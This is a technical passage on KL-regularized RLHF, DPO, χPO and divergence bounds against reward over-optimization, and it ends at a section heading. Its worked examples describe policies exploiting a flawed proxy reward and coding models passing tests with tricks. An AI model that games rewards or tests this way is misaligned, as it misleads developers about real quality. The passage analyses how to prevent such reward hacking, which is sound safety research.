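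Maximizing the reward with this penalty is therefore also a matching objective, whose target $\pi^*$ is the reference policy reweighted by the reward. If the model can't represent $\pi^*$ exactly, the best policy is the one it can represent with the smallest reverse KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

In the three-action example with $\beta = 1$, ordinary work gets a weight of 0.9 × e ≈ 2.4, good work gets 0.099 × e² ≈ 0.7 and the exploit gets 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22.0. The weights add up to about 25.2, so the system exploits the flaw about 87% of the time.

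| β | Chance of exploit | KL from reference (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (copying) | 0.1% | 0 | 1.108 | 1.048 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 0.001 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.59% | 0.008 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 7.8% | 0.28 | 1.84 | −2.84 |
| 1 | 87.4% | 5.67 | 8.89 | −43.5 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 6.91 | 10 | −50 |

In this example, no strength of KL penalty does better than copying the reference. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does better, earning 1.48, because it multiplies the probabilities of good work and the exploit by the same factor. Under the KL penalty, the factor grows with the score, so at $\beta = 1$ the exploit's factor is about 3,000 times that of good work.

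The odds of exploiting a scoring error therefore grow exponentially with the size of the error. Here, the odds of the exploit relative to ordinary work increase by a factor of $e^{9/\beta}$, which is about 6 at $\beta = 5$ and about 8,100 at $\beta = 1$. A penalty that keeps exploitation of one error rare can fail completely against a larger one. If the flaw awarded 36 points instead of 10, the system would exploit it about half the time even at $\beta = 5$, and at 100 points it would exploit it almost always.

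The exploit's rarity in the reference offers limited protection, because the reward needed to offset it grows only logarithmically. At $\beta = 5$, if the exploit were a thousand times rarer, it would need only 5 × ln 1,000, or about 35, more points to make up half of the system's behaviour.

### What happens in a training step

A developer can't apply the formula directly to a language model, because finding $Z$ would mean scoring every possible answer. Training instead changes the model in many small steps. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from just before this training. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reference often comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.

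At each step the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. The frozen copy then computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the simplest estimate of the penalty:

$$k_1 = \ln \pi(y_t\,|\,y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\,|\,y_{<t}).$$

Adding up the log ratios of an answer's tokens gives the log of the density ratio for the whole answer, and the average over the model's answers is the KL divergence. Small changes to individual tokens add up. If the model makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the reference did, the whole answer becomes about 13,800 times as likely. The log ratios then sum to about 9.5 nats, so a $\beta$ of 0.05 takes about 0.48 points off the answer's score.

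The estimate for a single token can be negative, although KL itself can't, and this makes $k_1$ noisy. A popular alternative is

$$k_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\,|\,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\,|\,y_{<t})}.$$

For a token with a 40% chance under the model and 20% under the reference, $k_1$ is 0.69 and $k_3$ is 0.19. With the percentages swapped, $k_1$ is −0.69 and $k_3$ is 0.31. The extra terms in $k_3$ average to zero, so both estimates have the right average.

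Training, however, depends on the gradient, the direction in which the penalty pushes the model. Two estimates of the penalty with the same average can push in different directions. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, as the original RLHF recipe does, or add it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four set-ups by training two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems.

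| Estimate | Where it enters | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | No | Unstable |
| $k_3$ | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| $k_3$ | Loss | No | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the average gradient of the penalty is zero. Probabilities must add up to 1, so pushing some tokens down pushes others up, and the effects cancel on average. Raising $\beta$, however large it gets, only adds noise and does not keep the model close to the reference.

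The last row is the version used in GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason. Training with it stayed stable, but the set-up with the correct gradient produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions from outside the training data. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) mentions that GRPO may have estimated the forward KL by accident. A stated $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without the code that applies it.

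Even with the same code, a fixed $\beta$ doesn't fix the distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended up at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they chose a target divergence instead and let $\beta$ adjust:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right).$$

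If the target is 10 nats and the model is at 15, the error is 50%. The rule caps this error at 20%, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the model is at 9 nats, $\beta$ falls by 1%.

### The anchor and the step limit

Many training algorithms also limit how far the model moves in one update, and this limit is easy to confuse with the anchor. For this limit, PPO, the algorithm in the original RLHF recipe, and its relative GRPO compare the model with a snapshot from just before the update rather than with the reference. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set percentage in the direction the reward favours, the algorithm stops pushing it further.

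The limit on how much a token's probability can change applies to each update separately. Suppose the limit is 20% and the reward keeps favouring a token that starts with a 10% chance. The first update can raise that chance to about 12%, the second to 14.4%, and the tenth to 62%. A penalty for leaving the original reference would grow with each of these updates.

Penalizing each update for leaving the latest snapshot of the policy makes reward maximization slower and steadier but doesn't stop it. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove an idealized version of this in *Listwise Policy Optimization*. If each update exactly maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ for leaving the latest snapshot, then after $t$ updates the policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\tau}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. As $t$ grows, the policy's average reward approaches the highest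 possible. Qu and colleagues focus on training without a penalty for leaving the original reference.

### Resetting the reference

A developer can also keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current model, so that the penalty is measured from there. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, usually reset the reference every 200 steps. They took the idea from Liu and colleagues (2025), who reset it when the reward stopped improving, to keep the penalty from dominating the reward.

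If each round of training reaches its optimum, the algebra is the same as for the step limit. The first round multiplies the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$. The second starts from that result and multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\big(e^{r(a)/\beta}\big)^k = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/(\beta/k)}.$$

This is the solution for a single round with penalty strength $\beta/k$. The first round needs no reset, so $k$ rounds involve $k-1$ resets. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ have the same solution as one round at $\beta = 0.06$.

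In the three-action example, over five rounds at $\beta = 5$, the chance of the exploit rises from 0.6% to 3.4%, 17%, 54% and then 87%. Each round uses the penalty that looked fairly safe in the table, but together the rounds undo its effect.

The equivalence holds only at the optimum, which real training doesn't reach exactly. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets produced a higher true reward than any fixed penalty they tried, so the result depends on how training proceeds as well as on the optimum.

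### Building the anchor into the loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, eliminates the separate reward model by using the equation for the reward derived above. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward equals $\beta$ times the log of the policy's density ratio, plus $\beta \ln Z$. The $\beta \ln Z$ term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared.

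RLHF already models the chance that a judge prefers one answer as the sigmoid $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards. Replacing the rewards with log-ratios gives a loss that depends only on the model and the reference:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the judge preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Training needs only a set of compared answers and never has to generate new ones.

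How strongly the reference anchors the model still depends on $\beta$. Suppose 90% of judges prefer the first answer. At $\beta = 1$, the model matches them once it has raised the odds of that answer over the other ninefold. At $\beta = 0.1$, it has to raise them by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If every judge prefers the first answer, the loss keeps falling as the odds rise, so it has no minimum at any value of $\beta$. The loss also compares only the answers in the data, so it constrains other answers only indirectly.

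The formula lets developers estimate the effect of changing $\beta$ without training again. Raising the density ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the power $\lambda$ and rescaling gives the optimal ratio for a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses an approximation of this rule to adjust $\beta$ separately for each pair of answers. DPO can reset its reference during training.

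### Reading the objective as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In the three-action example, the prior odds are 900 to 1 for ordinary work over the exploit. At $\beta = 1$, the evidence favours the exploit by 8,100 to 1, so the posterior odds are 9 to 1 for the exploit.

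On this reading, the penalty is useful even when the score is perfect. Without it, the best policy gives the single top-scoring answer every time, but people want more than one story or joke from a model. Korbak and colleagues also say that maximizing reward without the penalty makes language models degenerate, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution.

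It also distinguishes a wrong target distribution from training that fails to reach the target. The exploit in the example is purely a case of the wrong target, so better training would only match that target more closely.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian analogy offers little help in choosing $\beta$. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose determines the strength of the evidence, whereas here the developer sets it by hand.

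### When the target itself is narrow

Korbak and colleagues also credit the penalty with preserving a model's fluency and variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a formal argument for this. The penalty contains a bonus for randomness, and if the reference gives every action some probability, so does the optimal policy.

But a probability can be above zero and still be negligible. GX-Chen and colleagues compare any two answers under the optimal policy:

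$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference is equally likely to give either of two answers, and one scores 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.001$, reportedly a common setting, the higher-scoring answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. In practice the model would never give the other answer, though it may be nearly as good. This loss of variety results from the objective itself, not from a failure of training.

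The formula also shows that $\beta$ determines whether the policy favours a common answer or a rarer one that scores higher. In one of their simulations, a common answer scores 0.75 and one that is about 6.7 times rarer scores 1. The policy makes the two equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.13$, favouring the common answer above that value and the higher-scoring one below it. The same applies when the rare answer is an exploit. In the three-action example, the exploit becomes more likely than ordinary work once $\beta$ falls below about 1.32.

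When two answers have the same score, the last term is zero, so their probabilities keep the ratio they had under the reference, whatever $\beta$ is. For example, if the reference gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another with the same score, that answer stays 15 times as common.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training Qwen2.5-3B to answer either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the model already favoured. The objective doesn't fully explain this, because the optimal policy would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s. Training must have added to the collapse, particularly in any run that settled on 2.

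Other work agrees that the penalty offers partial protection. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked KL in both directions during training and found that a larger $\beta$ sharply reduced the reverse KL, which the penalty measures, but the forward KL fell much more slowly, which suggests that the model had dropped some of the reference's ways of solving a problem. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) is more favourable to the penalty. It finds that the penalty preserves variety if the base model is already capable, though it somewhat lowers training accuracy, but can limit how much a weak model improves.

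GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix that adds a bonus to the reward of every answer above a quality threshold for being rare in the reference. The bonus is just large enough to make all such answers equally likely under the optimal policy. With this change, many runs of the test with two numbers gave 1 and 2 about equally often. In a test of creative answers, the method's two versions averaged 1.45 and 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.28 and 1.32 for two standard algorithms.

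However, the fix relies on the score being right. Sometimes the only sign that an action is bad is that the reference rarely takes it. In the three-action example with a threshold of 2, the fix makes the exploit as common as good work, as if it were a good answer that the reference had missed. At $\beta = 1$ the system exploits the flaw 19% of the time and has a true reward of about −8.4, which is far better than −43.5 but much worse than the 1.11 from capping the proxy at 2.

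### When answers are only right or wrong

In mathematics and programming, a checker often gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, whether it knows one solution or a thousand. Dymetman shows that a small penalty breaks this tie. All correct answers get the same boost, so as $\beta$ approaches zero the optimal policy approaches the reference conditioned on being right:

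$$\pi^*(y) \to \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{A} \ \text{ if } y \text{ is correct, and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $A$ is the share of answers that the reference gets right. This is what a developer would get by sampling from the reference and throwing away every wrong answer. Of all the policies that are always right, it is the closest to the reference, at a KL divergence of $-\ln A$.

It is also what a quantilizer with $q = A$ would do. Suppose a coding model passes the tests 10% of the time, 9.9% with honest solutions and 0.1% with tricks that fool the tests. In the limit it passes every time, and 1% of its answers are tricks. The tricks become ten times as common but don't displace the honest solutions, because both score 1 and nothing can score higher.

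For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman also gives the share of correct answers at any penalty strength:

$$\mu = \frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - A + A\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

Reaching 90% correct answers takes a $\beta$ of about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and about 0.46 if it is right half the time. If the reference is already right 90% of the time, it needs no change. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the share of correct answers and calculating $\beta$ from it, since the same $\beta$ produces different shares for different models.

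Real models may not be able to represent the filtered reference, because doing so can require coordinating choices across a whole answer. Memorizing a few correct answers is much easier. With a small $\beta$, even a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety, so training can favour memorization.

Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as correct if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the reference produces one of them about 35% of the time. The model being trained picks each symbol based only on the previous one, so the first symbol can't directly influence the last. At $\beta = 0.2$, the model gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gave 97% to the sequence 0, 0, 0 alone. The filtered reference gives about half its probability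 to the six correct sequences that don't repeat one symbol throughout, which the trained model rarely produced.

The same kind of model could have stayed much closer to the filtered reference, but the version closest by forward KL was right only 39% of the time. Much of the loss of variety was therefore necessary for a model this limited to be accurate. A less limited model, which could represent the filtered reference exactly, also collapsed when Dymetman trained it from the original reference with a small enough $\beta$.

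## What a limit on distance guarantees

A developer can estimate how far a trained model has moved from its reference, but usually can't measure the harm that the proxy reward leaves out. A limit on distance protects against that harm only if a nearby policy can't be much more harmful than the reference. This depends on how distance is measured and on how rare and how large the harms are under the reference. A cap on the density ratio gives the strongest guarantee considered here. A limit on KL divergence, the measure developers normally use, gives a much weaker guarantee, and none for some kinds of error.

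### Three bounds on hidden cost

As with quantilizers, let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the hidden cost of an action, and write $w(a)$ for its density ratio, $\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$. The new policy's average cost is the reference's average with each action weighted by its ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,w(a)\,c(a).$$

If no ratio exceeds $t$, the average cost is at most $t$ times the reference's. This is the quantilizer's guarantee, and it requires only that the reference's average cost be finite.

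A limit on chi-squared divergence allows a few large ratios. To see what it guarantees, subtract the reference's average cost from both sides. The values of $w(a)-1$ average to zero under the reference, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c] = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\big(w(a)-1\big)\big(c(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c]\big).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of $w-1$ is the chi-squared divergence, and the average square of the other factor is the variance of the cost. Therefore

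$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c] + \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}\;\mathrm{SD}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(c),$$

where SD is the standard deviation. This bound requires the cost to have a finite variance.

The bound for KL follows from the solution to the KL-penalized objective. Whatever the reward, the average reward minus the penalty never exceeds $\beta \ln Z$. Putting the cost in place of the reward, and any positive number $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, gives

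$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{c/\lambda}\big].$$

One can pick whichever $\lambda$ makes the right-hand side smallest. But the average of $e^{c/\lambda}$ has to be finite for some $\lambda$, which is a much stricter condition than a finite variance because the exponential magnifies large costs. If large costs are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best $\lambda$ gives

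$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c] + \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The same inequality limits how much reward a policy can gain. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) points out that no algorithm can exceed this limit, because it depends only on the reference's rewards and the policy's distance from the reference.

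A rare disaster shows how much the three bounds differ. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a maximum density ratio of 10, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The table gives the highest possible probability of a disaster under any policy within each limit.

| Limit | Disaster is 1 in 1,000 under the reference | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
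| Density ratio at most 10 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| Chi-squared at most 9 | 9.6% | 0.30% | 0.0095% |
| KL at most 2.30 nats | 43% | 20% | 13% |

If the disaster becomes a million times rarer under the reference, its worst-case probability falls by a factor of a million with the ratio cap, about a thousand with the chi-squared limit, and only about three with the KL limit. A KL limit of a few nats therefore offers little protection against a disaster that people would almost never cause, if the proxy rewards it.

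Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, place all three distances on a single scale, the Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,w(a)^\alpha.$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1, equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha = 2$, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as $\alpha$ grows. It never decreases as $\alpha$ rises, so a limit at a higher order is at least as strict as the same limit at a lower one.

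### Policies at the same KL divergence

Ordinary reward maximization comes close to one of the worst cases in the table. The next table uses the three-action example again, where the exploit has a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −50. All three policies in it are about 2.30 nats from the reference.

| Policy | Good work | Exploit | Largest density ratio | Chi-squared | Proxy reward | True reward |
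|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 99% | 1% | 10 | 9 | 2.08 | 1.48 |
| Chi-squared penalty, $\beta \approx 0.055$ | 90.4% | 8.2% | 82 | 14 | 2.64 | −2.28 |
| KL penalty, $\beta \approx 1.34$ | 10.8% | 42.9% | 429 | 184 | 4.97 | −20.8 |

The KL-penalized policy exploits the flaw 42.9% of the time, and no policy within 2.30 nats could do so more than 43.2% of the time. It comes so close to the worst case because the harmful action has by far the highest score. The quantilizer also diverges by 2.30 nats, but mainly by making good work ten times as common. A developer who monitors only the KL divergence during training would see the same number for all three policies.

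The chi-squared penalty falls in between, because it makes the density ratio rise linearly with the score instead of exponentially. But no strength of chi-squared penalty beats copying the reference here, since proxy and true reward are negatively correlated across the reference's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues apply a chi-squared penalty to the states a policy visits, and they assume a positive correlation.

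### Total variation distance

Another common distance, total variation, is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one policy into the other:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\sum_a |\pi(a)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)|.$$

Total variation distance is easy to interpret, since no event's probability can differ between the policy and the reference by more than this distance. But moving 10% of the probability uses up the same distance whichever action receives it, so a reward maximizer moves all of it to the top-scoring action. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely than under the reference, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

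In the three-action example, a total variation limit of 10% lets the system shift ten percentage points from ordinary work to the exploit. The exploit then happens 10.1% of the time, and the true reward is about −4.05. A KL limit of 0.37 nats would allow about as many exploits. But if the reference used the exploit only once in a billion actions, the total variation limit would still allow it 10% of the time, while the KL limit would allow it only 2.3% of the time. If the reference never used it, any finite KL limit would rule it out, while the total variation limit would still allow 10%. Cohen and colleagues consider KL the better safeguard for this reason.

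### Heavy and light tails

The KL bound applies only if extreme values are rare enough. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{ax}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0.$$

Otherwise the tail is light, as it is for a bell curve. A power law has a heavy tail. For example, if the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$, a score above 100 turns up once in a million tries. If the chance were $e^{-x}$ instead, such a score would turn up about once in $10^{43}$ tries.

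With a heavy tail, the average of $e^{c/\lambda}$ is infinite for every $\lambda$, so the KL bound allows any cost. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference's proxy rewards have a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, so the lack of a guarantee isn't just a weakness of the proof.

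The construction starts by choosing a high threshold $m$ and a desired gain $g$. The new policy copies the reference, except that it scores above $m$ with probability $g/m$. Within each of the two groups, above and below $m$, the relative probabilities stay the same. Scores above $m$ now contribute at least $m \times g/m = g$ to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{g}{m}\,\ln\frac{1}{\Pr_{\text{ref}}(r > m)}.$$

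As $m$ rises, the first factor shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. The logarithm grows more slowly than $m$ when the tail is heavy, so the product goes to zero.

For example, if scores follow the $1/x^3$ power law and start at 1, the reference's average score is 1.5. With $g = 10$, the construction gives the following policies.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, reference | Chance, new policy | Average score | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
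|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.020 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The average score is about eleven times the reference's in every row, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Chi-squared divergence rises, so a limit on it would rule these policies out. If the gain increased slowly with the threshold, the average score would grow without limit while the KL divergence still went to zero. The proxy reward minus a KL penalty then has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

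If the true reward is light-tailed, the KL bound applies to it, so a policy with a KL divergence near zero has almost the same average true reward as the reference. The system appears to have improved enormously, but its true reward has barely changed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the harms are heavy-tailed too, the same construction can produce unlimited average harm at a KL divergence near zero. The harm would also be hard to notice, since the policy in the last row behaves unusually only once in 100,000 answers.

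The proof also covers multi-step tasks in which each action fully determines the next state, such as a language model writing text one word at a time.

### When the errors are light-tailed

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also gives a positive result for a proxy that equals the true reward plus an error. If the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, the best policy under a KL penalty has a higher true reward than the reference. If the true reward has no upper limit, the policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

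For example, suppose the true reward and the error each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The KL-penalized policy then raises both averages by $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy is 4 nats from the reference, and the average true reward and average error each rise by 2, so half of the apparent gain is real.

The same distinction matters for a satisficer that chooses at random among options above a threshold. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that, as the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its original level if the error is independent and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, the average true reward grows without limit.

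This guarantee requires the error to be independent of the true reward. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward follows a standard bell curve, and the proxy is exactly right except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it has a large bell-shaped error. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward. Yet almost all of the highest scores belong to mediocre options with large positive errors, because a large error is far more common than an equally large true reward. In the limit, selecting harder can't raise the average true reward above 1.

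### Tests on real reward models

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They couldn't observe the errors directly, so they looked at the tail of the reward, which would normally be heavy if the error's tail were heavy.

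Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly like bell curves. Starling's scores on random text were harder to interpret because one outlier suggested a heavy tail, while another test was consistent with a light one. Llama's text is the more relevant case because nobody uses a policy that writes random tokens.

Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so *Catastrophic Goodhart* also searched for token sequences with the highest possible Starling scores. The best one scored 2.2377, but Llama would almost never write it (its log-probability was about −1,340). A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would be 13.35 nats from the reference. The paper reports a reward gain of 0.02571, but the scores it lists, 2.2377 and an average of 0.3329, give 0.019. (The reported gain would be right if the average were −0.3329.) Either gain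 is tiny for such a large divergence. Keeping only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's own answers would produce the same divergence and raise the reward far more.

The search covered only a small part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out rare sequences with enormous scores. A model that scores texts of limited length can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because it can give only finitely many scores. The practical question is whether the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

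Earlier experiments had found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. The positive result would rule this out if errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, since the features a reward model scores too highly may also make an answer worse. If so, light tails aren't enough to make a KL penalty safe.

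A heavy tail doesn't make failure certain either, because the theorem shows only that policies with huge proxy rewards and tiny divergences exist, not that training will find them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso think reward and divergence would more likely grow together during training, which might allow real improvement. They worry more about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is large, a system can raise it more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by using its limited divergence to improve its answers.

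A developer could avoid the heavy-tail problem by capping the reward of each answer, but this can distort the goal if real outcomes are heavy-tailed. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap. Another option is to limit a stricter distance than KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that limits on Rényi divergence of order above 1 keep the reward gain finite for a family of heavy tails where KL limits fail to do so. In their experiments, with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order penalties kept the proxy closer to the intended reward than KL penalties did.

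### Chi-squared preference optimization

DPO, which trains a model directly on compared answers, has KL built into its loss. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace it with a stricter penalty by changing one line. Where DPO uses the logarithm of each answer's density ratio, their method, χPO, uses

$$\phi(z) = z + \ln z,$$

so that the loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ becomes

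$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\right) - \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right).$$

They also clip the difference inside the sigmoid to a fixed range. The added $z$ comes from a chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm comes from a KL penalty. They keep the KL penalty because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the algebra that lets DPO work without a reward model.

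The extra term hardly matters for small ratios but dominates for large ones. In the earlier case where 90% of judges prefer one answer and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO had to raise the odds by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If the rejected answer keeps its original probability, χPO matches the judges' 90% preference once the preferred answer is about 20 times as likely as before. In general, if rewards range from 0 to $R$, the largest density ratio under the best policy is of order $1 + R/\beta$ with the mixed penalty, but can be of order $e^{R/\beta}$ with KL alone. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these expressions equal 11 and about 22,000.

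The guarantee uses Cauchy–Schwarz again, with the reward model's error in place of the hidden cost. DPO and χPO both learn a reward implicitly, and more data makes it more accurate on the reference's answers. If its average squared error there is $\varepsilon^2$, then up to constant factors its average error on another policy's answers is at most

$$\sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

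A typical error of 0.1 points can grow to about 1 point at a chi-squared divergence of 99. The penalty grows faster than this possible error, so the penalty can offset the error before the policy exploits it.

Huang and colleagues compare the trained policy with any other policy $\pi^*$. With $C = 1+\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the trained policy's true reward falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most about

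$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The middle term is the loss from the penalty holding the policy back, and the last is the loss from over-optimization. With the best $\beta$, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$ for $n$ comparisons. If the policy being competed with always takes an action that the reference takes half the time, $C = 2$. If the reference takes that action once in a thousand times, $C = 1{,}000$, and the same guarantee needs 500 times as much data. For DPO, the amount of data needed can depend on the least well-covered policy the model could represent, even when a good, well-covered policy exists.

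Their four-action example shows how this happens. The reference takes a safe action, with reward 0.5, half the time. It takes two others very rarely, with probability $1/(2n)$ each. One of these rare actions has reward 1 and the other 0, and the remaining, common action also has reward 0. A dataset of $n$ comparisons may well include neither rare action, and then it can't show which one is good. Suppose the learned reward swaps the two, with $n = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$. DPO then takes the bad rare action about 60% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.20, less than the reference's 0.255. χPO takes it about 3% of the time and averages 0.47. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 would increase DPO's average to 0.42, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no $\beta$ makes DPO perform well.

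The guarantee requires that the model can represent the best policy under the penalty, that the judges' choices follow the sigmoid formula used in RLHF, and that the compared answers come from the reference policy. The bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, including circular ones.

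### How χPO performs in practice

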